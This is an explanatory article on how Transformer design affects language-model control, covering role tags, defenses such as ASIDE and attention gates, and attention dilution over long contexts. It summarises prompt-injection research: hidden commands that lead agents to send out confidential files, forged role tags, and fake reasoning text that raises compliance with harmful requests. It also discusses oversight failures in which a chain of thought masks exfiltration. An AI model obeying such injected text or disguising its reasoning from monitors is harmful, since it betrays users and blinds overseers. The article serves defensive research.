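# How Transformer architecture affects the control and failure modes of language models

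## The parts of a Transformer and three meanings of control

A Transformer is a type of neural network in which the representation of each word depends on the words around it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and on vectors of what size. Training, not the architecture, sets the values of the network's billions of numerical parameters, also called weights.

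Within this plan, builders choose how many layers to stack, how much earlier text the model stores, and whether every layer has access to all of it. Many current models differ somewhat from the 2017 design. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a public record of architecture research, describes hybrids, which mix different types of layer, as a mainstream choice. For example, Qwen3.5 has one layer of full attention for every three layers of a different type, and OLMo 3 has one for every three that cover only a nearby window of text. Builders make these choices largely for accuracy, speed and cost, but the choices also determine the form in which an instruction reaches the model, which internal quantities an engineer can read or change, and how much computation takes place between one piece of readable text and the next.

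### From prompt to next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) follow the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through a chat system. Software puts the developer's system prompt, a line describing a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, before the question and adds role tags that mark the source of each part. A tokenizer then splits the whole string into 29 tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary, so the tags, the system prompt and the question become one list of integers.

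Each token's number selects a row of a trained table. That row, a vector of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, is the token's embedding. The network also needs information about the token's position in the sequence. The simplest method adds a second vector for the position, while other designs build relative position into the attention step. The resulting vector starts the token's residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Each layer updates the stream twice, once by attention and once by a feed-forward network.

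For attention, the network multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices and gets three new vectors. The query stands for the current token in a comparison with the tokens before it. The key stands for an earlier token in that comparison, and the value is the content that the earlier token contributes to the result. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

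softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of query and key, higher where the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works well. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for any one query are positive and sum to one. Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token receives the three value vectors mixed in those proportions.

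Nearly all chat models are decoder-only Transformers. In these models, a mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, so information only flows forward through the text. An earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." At the word "it", the network has no access to "tired", so the vector there may carry something of both the chicken and the road. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original Transformer had 8 heads per layer. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers.

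The feed-forward network handles every token's vector separately. It widens the vector, sets the negative entries to zero and narrows it again:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original Transformer, the feed-forward network expanded each token's vector from 512 to 2,048 dimensions, then reduced it back to 512. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. These networks process each token separately, so only attention can carry information from one token to another.

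Neither operation overwrites the vector. Each reads a rescaled copy of it and adds its own output:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FFN(norm(x))

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written so far. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it, which makes the stream a natural place to inspect a model or intervene in it. But Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the first half of a 50-layer Transformer as the stream has dimensions, so signals have to share dimensions. The researchers expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

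After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". For the question about Darwin's book, "Charles" should get a high probability. This completes one forward pass, and the software then picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token or the surrounding program stops it.

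### What carries over between passes

Because information only flows forward through the text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. The software can therefore store them in a KV cache instead of running the whole text through the network again for every new token. The network computes a query, key and value only for the new token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache, which grows with the length of the text.

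The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once. In recent models, it can be hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. It holds the system prompt, the conversation, any documents or web pages the software has fetched, and the model's own output. The weights do not change during a conversation so, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from a prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

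A model can use its own output as working space. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first elicited such text by putting worked examples in the prompt, and developers now train models to produce it by default. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another, but once the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. People can also read the chain of thought, though it may not accurately describe the computation.

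### Pretraining and post-training

Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. In an example Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it returned a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That continuation makes some sense, since requests often come in lists.

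Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is preferable, and often on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Refusals of harmful requests also come largely from this phase. None of this requires changing the layers, the attention formula or the residual stream. Because a model with the same architecture can ignore an instruction before post-training and follow it afterwards, we should be cautious about blaming disobedience on architecture.

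### Three meanings of control

People use the word "controllability" for different things. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, covers observing a system's state, moving between states and transferring control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark for the limits of controllability across domains and levels of behavioral detail. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines the related term steerability as how effectively engineering interventions can change a system's behavior. It distinguishes authorized steering by builders and users from unauthorized steering by attackers, which matters because anyone with access to a model's internal controls can use them.

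For language models it helps to separate control by instruction, control from inside, and oversight.

Control by instruction means that the model follows instructions from the people entitled to direct it and from no one else. Prompt injection is a failure of this kind of control. For example, someone hides a command in a web page, and an agent with access to the user's bank account reads the page and follows the command, emptying the account. The architecture clearly contributes to this failure, because the user's request and the page's text reach the network as tokens in a single sequence, but it is harder to say how much.

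Control from inside means that engineers can change the model's behavior predictably by altering its weights or its internal activity. It fails when a change they expect to work has no effect or the wrong effect. *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of Transformer failures, describes an example from Jain and colleagues. Many researchers had taken attention weights as a record of which words a network relied on. Jain and colleagues replaced the attention weights with very different ones, which shifted the focus to other words, and the predictions hardly changed. This is a reason not to assume that engineers can control a model through an internal quantity just because they can observe it. However, the networks tested were mostly small recurrent ones with an attention layer, so the finding applies to large Transformers only by analogy.

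Oversight means that people can find out what a model is doing and stop it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a UK AI Security Institute report based on 25 expert interviews, divides the work into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An operator who controls the software running the model can easily stop it between any two tokens, but knowing when to do so is hard. Oversight fails if an agent copies confidential files to an outside server while its chain of thought describes a routine backup, and the monitor reading that text raises no alarm.

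Researchers also use the term "CoT controllability", which is confusing because here the model has the control. The term means a model's ability to shape its own reasoning text on demand, and a high value is bad for overseers. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites earlier work in which this ability increased with model size. However, the paper calls the relation between CoT controllability and monitorability (how well an observer can detect what a model is doing) underexplored, and notes that its tasks may not capture the ability to plant misleading content.

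A model can be controllable in one of these three senses but not in another. It may follow its user's instructions faithfully even though nobody can read the computation it uses to do so. A model with public weights is easy to adjust from inside, including by someone who wants to train away its refusals.

### When is the architecture to blame?

The single stream of tokens may have caused the agent to obey the web page. It may also be that the developer's post-training included too few examples of hostile text, that a larger model would have recognized the trick, or that the application put the page in the wrong place in the prompt. Another company's agent may resist the attack, but it will probably differ on all these points at once.

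Few published experiments can separate the causes. Wang and colleagues observe that companies rarely document which architectural ideas succeeded, which they abandoned, and why. University groups publish, but because their compute is limited, they often test an idea at one small model size, against baselines that vary from paper to paper. An advantage at that size may not hold in larger models.

Evidence about the effects of architecture comes in three grades. The strongest is a proof about what a class of networks can compute. Such proofs start by defining the class precisely. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) defines a decoder-only Transformer layer by layer and specifies how many bits represent each number. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) also fixes the number of layers and heads and the widths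 of the vectors, and proves each result for one of two types of attention. If no network in a class can solve a problem in one forward pass, no amount of training will change that. A proof that some network in the class can solve it is less conclusive, because training may never find the right weights. Neither kind of proof shows whether a model will do what its user asks.

In a matched comparison, researchers train two models that differ in one design choice and keep the data and training the same. Wang and colleagues call for the same training data, tokenizer and validation text, first at five compute budgets that span a factor of 100 and then in models with a billion parameters. They compare models only at the end of each training stage, because rankings can reverse while the learning rate comes down. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) goes further in some respects. It trained 64 models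 from scratch, in pairs with and without an added component called Canon layers, and matched data order, random seed, depth and width as well. It tested the models before post-training, because otherwise a difference could have come from the post-training data or objectives. This method is sound, but base models barely follow instructions, so the cleanest comparisons provide the least evidence about instruction-following, which is a limitation for anyone interested in control.

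Exact matching is sometimes impossible. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary left-to-right models with models that fill in masked text, using the same data, training steps and hardware. The diffusion model still has 31.6% more parameters, which the paper attributes to the requirements of its design. Matching can also fail without anyone noticing. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed some position-related terms from attention and gave both versions the same random seed. Yet 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of parameters) that the versions had in common started from different values, because the two programs used random numbers in a different order. Once the researchers copied the starting values across, an apparent interaction between architecture and training data went from −0.69 to 0.07, with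 an interval that included zero. The smaller architecture still performed worse overall.

A matched comparison can also show that the architecture did not cause a behavior. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared a Transformer with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, each trained with six random seeds on the same sequences at the same steps. The models went through consistent phases of behavior.

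The weakest grade of evidence is a comparison of released models, which differ in data, training and often size as well as architecture. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) first compared the speed of Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B on different versions of the serving software. A second test used one version for both, but the models still differed in generation, training, scale and tokenizer. A gap between two such models matters to someone choosing which to deploy, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much the hybrid design contributed. Better evidence is often unavailable for the largest models because few organizations could afford to train a second model that differs only in architecture. The case for an architectural cause is stronger when models from unrelated developers share a design feature and fail in the same way, and stronger still if a small matched pair reproduces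 the failure.

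## Instructions and data in one stream of text

When an agent summarizes a web page, the network receives the page and the user's request as a single sequence of tokens and uses the same embedding table for both. The word "send" therefore starts with the same vector whether the user typed it or a stranger hid it in the page. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) points out that attention scores depend only on the content of the query and key vectors and have no term for where either token came from.

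Other software keeps commands and data apart. For example, an operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that the bytes of a downloaded picture never run as a program. A standard Transformer has no such mechanism, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an important reason why prompt injection works.

The usual substitute for separate channels is role tags, which mark text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. But a tag is a token with an embedding, and its influence on later text depends on what the model learned in training. The network can't block everything between tool tags from affecting the output, because a summary of a page returned by a tool has to depend on that page. The model has to use the page's content without following any instructions in it.

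### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool outputs. A command inside a retrieved document has the lowest rank and should be treated only as information. The model learns this hierarchy from examples during post-training, and its architecture stays the same.

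How well this works varies a lot between models. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a structured data format or in plain prose. Given only one instruction of a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Compared with a control in which both instructions were in the user's message, moving one to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely.

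So a single stream of tokens does not prevent a model from deferring to the system prompt. These are released models that differ in training, size and chat format, and any of these could explain the spread in results. Within the Gemma 4 family, the larger models deferred more. Gemma-3-27B's chat format has no separate system role and places the system prompt inside the user's turn, which may be why the choice of channel made a difference of only 2 points. Conflicts over formatting are also a milder test than an attack, because an attacker will try to disguise who is speaking.

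### Role confusion

A model may resist an injected command because it identifies the text as tool output, or because it learned in training that such requests are usually attacks. A model that only recognizes known attacks remains exposed to new ones. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models internally represent the source of a text.

The researchers used a role probe, a linear classifier that takes a token's internal vector and returns a probability for each of five roles: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to detect the style of the text instead of its tag, because text in user tags also sounds like a user. The researchers therefore wrapped each passage of web text in all five kinds of tag. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could only learn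 how the tags changed the internal vectors.

They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as chain of thought, while the user's and assistant's text scored 3% and 5%. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as chain of thought and 2% as user text. The probes had learned only from tags, but they responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" similarly.

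These three figures come from one conversation. Ye and colleagues also ran a broader test using 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they placed the users' messages inside tool tags, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

To test whether misreading a role changes a model's behavior, the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Without this text, six models had complied with at most 4% of the requests, either in their original form or with standard attacks. With it, compliance exceeded 80% on three of them and ranged from 17% to 52% on three models in the GPT-5 family. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Style did matter. When another model rewrote the same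 arguments without the phrasing characteristic of model reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the average score as chain of thought fell from 79% to 29%.

The researchers also ran 1,000 trials in which an agent with access to a confidential file had to summarize web pages. Each page contained the same hidden command to send the file to an outside server, but the text around the command came from one of 212 templates, some of which simply claimed that the user had written it. Ye and colleagues scored how strongly the command registered as user text and grouped the trials by that score. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The relationship also held among the templates that claimed user authorship, so the claim alone doesn't explain it. The score is available before the model writes anything, so it could serve as a warning.

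This is good evidence that role confusion predicts attack success, but weaker evidence that it causes attacks to succeed, because rewording that raises the probe's score may also affect the model in other ways. Ye and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Nobody retrained these models to represent roles better, so the experiments show the results of current training but not the limits of what a Transformer can learn.

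Role tags also influence models more than these results might suggest. A tokenizer normally turns a role tag into a single reserved token, but the same characters can also be encoded as ordinary word pieces, depending on software that the operator controls. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which a tool's output contained forged tags, and varied only this encoding. On three of four model families, attacks succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points more often when the forged tags became reserved tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was at most 8 points, because the model usually inferred the forged turn from the text. In all three pairs of base and post-trained models compared, post-training strengthened the preference for reserved tokens, which means that much of a tag's authority is learned.

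Operators can therefore block many forgeries at the tokenizer, but the standard setting leaves gaps. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 67 different tokenizer configurations, 33 of which left the tags for tool output unprotected. An attacker who searched for substitutes for the blocked tags also regained most of the success that blocking had removed. Attackers can imitate writing style as well as tags, and both influence the model.

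### Marking the source in the embeddings

The application usually has a record of where each piece of text came from. An email program, for example, can distinguish text its user typed from text that arrived in a message. Several designs pass this information to the network as a label on every token. The label is separate from the text, so an attacker can't change it by what they write.

Instructional segment embedding (ISE), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned vector for a token's role to that token's embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, "send" had the embedding (3, 1), and the data role had the vector (0.5, −0.5). When "send" came from a document, it would enter the model as (3.5, 0.5).

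ASIDE, short for architecturally separated instruction-data embeddings, instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, the rotation turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), so "send" stays at (3, 1) in an instruction and becomes (−1, 3) in a document. The two vectors have the same length, and they are at right angles because their dot product, 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3, is 0. The rotation also preserves the relations among data words, so the network can reuse much of what it learned in pretraining. For example, if "mail" is (2, 2), its dot product with "send" is 8, and the rotated vectors (−2, 2) and (−1, 3) have the same dot product. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and ASIDE applies the same rotation to each pair of coordinates. It adds no trainable parameters.

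Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each of six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: a standard one with delimiters and a prompt that explained which part was data, one with ISE, and one with ASIDE. The versions shared the same fine-tuning procedure and data, which contained no attacks.

To measure separation, the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores high if it carries out the instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. The researchers measured utility as the share of instructions in this dataset that the model carried out. The table gives results for four of the models, in percent.

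| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, standard | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

Utility fell in the other two models, from 70.3% to 63.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% in Mistral 7B, which also gained the most separation, 44.1 points. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle measure, because a separate test of response quality showed no loss. They may be right, but the paper's claim of separation "without performance loss" is still somewhat overstated.

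ISE did not consistently improve separation, perhaps because the network partly undid its learned offset. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input with both ISE and ASIDE. In later layers, ISE's advantage over the standard model mostly disappeared, while ASIDE's rotation persisted and its classifier accuracy remained the highest. In tests on Qwen3 8B, separation peaked at a rotation of 90 degrees and declined at smaller and larger angles.

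ASIDE also reduced the success rate of prompt injection without safety training. Averaged across models, the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for commands hidden in ordinary text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for commands hidden in code. On a benchmark of stronger attacks, it fell from about 45% to 28% or 36%, depending on where the injection appeared, and for some models it did not fall. When the researchers gave only the injected words their unrotated embeddings, an ASIDE model followed them almost twice as often, which is evidence that the rotation helps cause the reduction.

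All these tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that calls tools. They made several attempts, but the resulting models could not call tools reliably and completed at most 10% of tasks on four agent benchmarks. Accuracy on hard exam questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, also fell from 68.3% to 52.1%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the single-turn training data caused these failures, in which case better data might help. So far, though, ASIDE has not worked well in the agents that most need protection.

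### Marking the source in attention

A label can also act inside attention, where it affects how much one token takes from another. Zhang and colleagues combine a label in the embedding with a learned number that they add to each attention score:

score = q · k / √d + B(source of q, source of k)

A strongly negative B for attention from the model's own tokens to untrusted text makes the weight on that text very small. The paper reports near-zero attack success, compared with up to 32.5% for the unprotected Llama 3 8B. However, in the training data and the test set drawn from it, only the injected command was labeled untrusted, while the document around it had the same label as the user's input. In practice, a developer knows that a whole web page is untrusted but not which sentence is the attack. If the whole page is labeled untrusted, the same suppression may prevent the model from using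 it.

Heads of Security, a design proposed by Shilov and colleagues, gives each attention head its own gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention weights on tokens with a given label. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a web page. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the page, the weights become 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to about 91% and 9%. Another head can keep its gate for the page near 1, so the model can still read the page. Training changes only the gates, of which there are 46,080 in a model with 70 billion parameters.

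The experiments compared this design with SecAlign, which trains a model with an unchanged architecture to prefer responses that follow the user over responses that follow an injected command. Both methods used the same preference data. The tests included an attacking model that learned from its failures, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. The strongest attacker succeeded in 97% of cases against the unprotected gpt-oss-20b, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, succeeded in 36% of cases.

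Attacks can still get past the gates. One with full access to the weights succeeded in half of the cases against the gated gpt-oss-20b, although this took about three times as much computation as against the other versions. Llama 3.3 70B also completed fewer tasks on one of the agent benchmarks with the gates (18.3%) than without them (33.7%). The method requires attention that assigns an explicit weight to each earlier token, so it cannot be applied directly to the linear attention layers in some hybrid models.

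Using Ye and colleagues' role probes, Shilov and colleagues found that the gates made tool output register more clearly as tool output and injected commands register less as user text. This supports the role-confusion account and shows that a small architectural change can improve how a model represents roles. The gated model obeyed fewer injected commands, but it also unexpectedly reported fewer of them, which makes oversight harder. When the task was to summarize emails and point out any injected instructions, the unprotected gpt-oss-20b flagged 11% of the injected instructions and the gated version flagged 3%.

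### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that standard Transformers cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection. Their theorem covers models in which trusted and untrusted text pass through the same representations, no part of the architecture enforces the distinction, and the same computation produces decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool. It does not cover models that process the two kinds of text in separate encoders, models whose attention masks forbid certain connections, or systems in which outside software decides on tool calls.

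The goal is to guarantee semantic-faithful control, which means the model should make the same control decisions whenever two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing. For example, encoding the text differently or adding a meaningless string to the end should not turn a refusal into compliance.

The proof starts with the problem of telling from an internal vector whether a text was trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

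½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time. For the input embeddings, some overlap is certain because instructions and data share words. In the samples that Pant and colleagues examined, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in system prompts also occurred in users' messages.

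To use the untrusted text at all, the model must attend to it from the position producing the answer, so the text can influence control decisions. The same meaning can also be expressed in endless ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so good behavior on the training examples does not guarantee good behavior on others. Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect semantic-faithful control is impossible in such a model.

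I̶n̶ ̶later layers, however, the overlap is an assumption.

A token's vector there can carry information about the tags before it, so a network could in principle separate trusted and untrusted text completely. Pant and colleagues offer a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B in support of the assumption. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 in layer 8, then fell to 0.76 in layer 31. But the formula uses total variation (TV), and two distributions that never overlap can still have a small maximum mean discrepancy. The groups also contained different texts, so the measurement mixes differences in source with differences in style, a problem Ye and colleagues took care to avoid.

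The paper also treats role tags as forgeable, but whether they are depends on the deployment. Zhan and colleagues' experiments show that an operator's tokenizer can prevent untrusted text from producing the reserved tokens, although many configurations don't.

The last step of the proof has a bigger gap. It goes from the premise that finite training can't certify a model's behavior on every rewording to the conclusion that the model fails on some rewording. That doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on inputs that nobody has tested. By the same reasoning, almost any system that learns from examples would fail on some input.

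Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every injected command, however an attacker phrased it, would satisfy the definition because its decisions would depend only on meaning. A model could also resist every injection and still violate the definition by failing to recognize a harmful request in an unusual encoding. In the paper's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five types of injection. The injected text changed the length and wording of their answers, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly violate their definition.

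A weaker conclusion still holds: good results on a finite set of attacks do not guarantee security, and training alone can't guarantee it either. This doesn't settle how rare failures can become, which is what most operators need to know, or how much separation is enough. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of a design that their theorem does not cover, but ASIDE separates instructions from data only in the input vectors. Later layers can still mix the two, and some attacks on ASIDE models succeeded. Software outside the model can give a firmer guarantee for particular actions, for example by blocking every upload that the user has not approved.

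### Security and fidelity to the task

A model can also avoid following injected commands by skipping any text that looks like a command. This may be harmless in a summary, but a translation should include every sentence, even those that sound like orders. Standard security tests count the omission as a success in both cases.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,168 examples that distinguishes between obeying inserted text, treating it as data and ignoring it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document that contains the inserted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California", a model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The paper defines security as the share of cases in which the model does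 not obey the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore it.

None of the 48 configurations tested did well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, compare architectural defenses with fine-tuning. The rows need not add up to 100, because a model can both obey the inserted text and process it as data.

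| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| ISE | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |

SecAlign leaves the architecture unchanged, yet it produced fewer hijacks than ASIDE and processed more of the inserted text correctly. The comparison is uneven because SecAlign's training includes injected commands and ASIDE's original training does not. It still shows that a model can do well against fixed attacks without an architectural label. Hermon and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, against whom SecAlign did much worse than the attention gates in separate testing.

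Training also accounts for some of the lost fidelity. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of the 8B model further, with examples that ranked processing the inserted text first, ignoring it second and obeying it last. On document editing, a task absent from this extra training, the share of cases in which the model ignored the inserted text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. The model still obeyed the text less than 1% of the time.

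The problem also occurs in agents. In 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the injected action, but their fidelity ranged from 53% to 73%.

How much fidelity to give up depends on the application. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. If C_sec is the cost of a hijack and C_fid the cost of losing legitimate text, dropping the passage is the better choice when the probability of an attack exceeds

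C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

For an agent that can move money, a hijack might do 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate passage, so the agent should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service that can't take any actions, the harms might be reversed, and the threshold would then be 99%.

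## How attention divides its weight over a long context

Suppose a system prompt tells an agent never to delete files, and the agent then reads half a million tokens of documents and tool output. The rule is still in the context window and the KV cache. But an attention head's weights are positive and sum to one, so each additional document takes some weight away from the rule.

### Dilution

Take a head in which one instruction token scores g higher than each of n other tokens, and the others all score the same. The instruction's weight is

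e^g / (e^g + n)

For a gap of 8, e^g is about 2,981, so the weight is about 0.75 among 1,000 rivals, 0.03 among 100,000 and 0.003 among a million. Solving for g gives the gap that holds the weight at a chosen level p:

g = ln n + ln(p / (1 − p))

For one token to keep 0.75 of the attention weight among a million competing tokens, its score must exceed theirs by 14.9, and each tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3 to the required gap. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) both derive this logarithmic requirement. The required gap grows slowly, but the attention formula doesn't widen the actual gap as the text gets longer, so the network has to learn to do it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* suggests that ordinary training may not push the network enough to learn this when relevant facts are thinly scattered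 through filler.

Trained heads differ from this toy model in several ways. Most tokens in a real context score well below the best match, so the effective number of competing tokens is much smaller than n. The harmful ones score almost as high as the best match, such as tokens in other sentences that look like instructions. Heads also have different functions, and one that always attends to the previous token is hardly affected by the length of the text. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a uniform correction for length is inadequate for this reason. An instruction can also reach the answer indirectly, through a token soon after it that absorbs its content and passes it on to later tokens. However, *Let's (not) just put things in Context* shows that the fraction of the instruction's original signal that an intermediate token can carry is at most that token's attention weight on the instruction.

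Measured attention still follows the toy model fairly well in some cases. *LaPA²* (2025) studied text generation with a fixed prefix that steers the output. The prefix's share of attention fell approximately as C / (t + D), where t is the number of tokens generated and C and D are constants. This is the expected rate if all positions have the same average score.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied dilution in contexts of up to about a million tokens. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code number of the document that answers a question. They used 256 documents at a time in training and 500 to 10,000 in the tests. The model processed each document separately and numbered its positions from the same starting point, so unfamiliar positions can't explain a failure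 on larger collections.

On web search questions, accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. In the layer where the model determined the first digit of its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the total size of that output shrank by only 36%. With 10,000 documents, the layer was writing almost entirely an average of irrelevant documents to the residual stream.

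Multiplying the attention scores by s log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a tuned constant, makes the gap grow with the collection. If the right document originally scores Δ above a typical rival, its weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which no longer shrinks with N once sΔ exceeds 1. A version of the model with this scaling got about 17% right with 10,000 documents.

Dilution explains only part of the decline. The right document's raw score also fell as the collection grew. A conventional retriever built from the same base model, which compares the question with one document at a time and has no softmax to dilute, dropped from 95.5% to 20.2%. Larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one, which makes the task itself harder. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on this test, and dilution may not be the only cause there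 either.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Because attention weights must sum to one, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. For example, a head that matches closing brackets with opening ones has no useful target in a sentence without brackets. Trained Transformers tend to put this weight on the first token, which every later token can attend to, and this makes the first token an attention sink. If the sink's value vector is small, the head then adds little to the residual stream.

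*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a token matters to the content of the answer.

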